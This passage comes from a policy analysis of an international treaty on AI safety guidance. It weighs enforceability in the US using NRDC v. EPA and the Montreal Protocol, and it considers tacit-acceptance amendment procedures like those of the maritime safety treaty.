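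A treaty in force also tends to last longer than a memorandum or a minister's request. Most treaties require a state to give notice months before it leaves, and its departure is visible to other governments.

### The case against it

A treaty binds states, so each country that joined would normally still need a domestic law or regulation to bind developers. The US, where most of the leading developers are based, is also unlikely to join soon. CAISI's mandate includes opposing burdensome foreign regulation, and a formal treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the senators voting. Without the US, the treaty's requirements could apply to American developers only if they wanted to sell their models in countries that had joined.

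The methods may also be too new to write into a treaty. Codex had more than 30 years of work behind it before trade law relied on its standards. A treaty tied to the July 2026 version of the guidance would not cover AI agents.

A treaty that refers to the guidance "as amended" would stay current, but this wording creates a constitutional problem in the US. *NRDC v. EPA* (2006) concerned the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. The treaty phased out the pesticide methyl bromide but let the parties agree on exemptions for critical uses. After the US ratified it, the parties adopted decisions on how much methyl bromide the US could use and on drawing from existing stocks. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, argued that the Environmental Protection Agency had allowed more new production than those decisions permitted.

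The federal appeals court in Washington, DC, held that the decisions were political commitments between governments, not law that American courts could enforce. If they were law, an international body could change Americans' legal duties without a vote in Congress, which the court thought would raise serious constitutional questions. The court avoided those questions by interpreting the treaty and the Clean Air Act as not making the decisions enforceable law.

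The ruling does not prevent the US from joining a treaty that cites one dated version of the guidance. But if the Network added a chapter on agents to a later version in 2028, an American court would probably treat the chapter like the decisions on methyl bromide, unless Congress or an authorised agency had adopted it. Depending on the treaty's wording, the US could still be obliged to the other parties under international law to comply, but a developer in the US could ignore the chapter.

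The drafters could deal with this by separating agreement between governments from domestic law. The main treaty on safety at sea uses "tacit acceptance" for most technical amendments. A change takes effect on a set date unless more than a third of the parties, or parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage, object. A single state can also opt out of a change by objecting to it. An AI treaty could use a similar procedure between governments and require each party to put accepted changes into domestic law by a deadline. In the US, Congress could authorise an agency to do this by regulation and to reject any chapter it thought mistaken.
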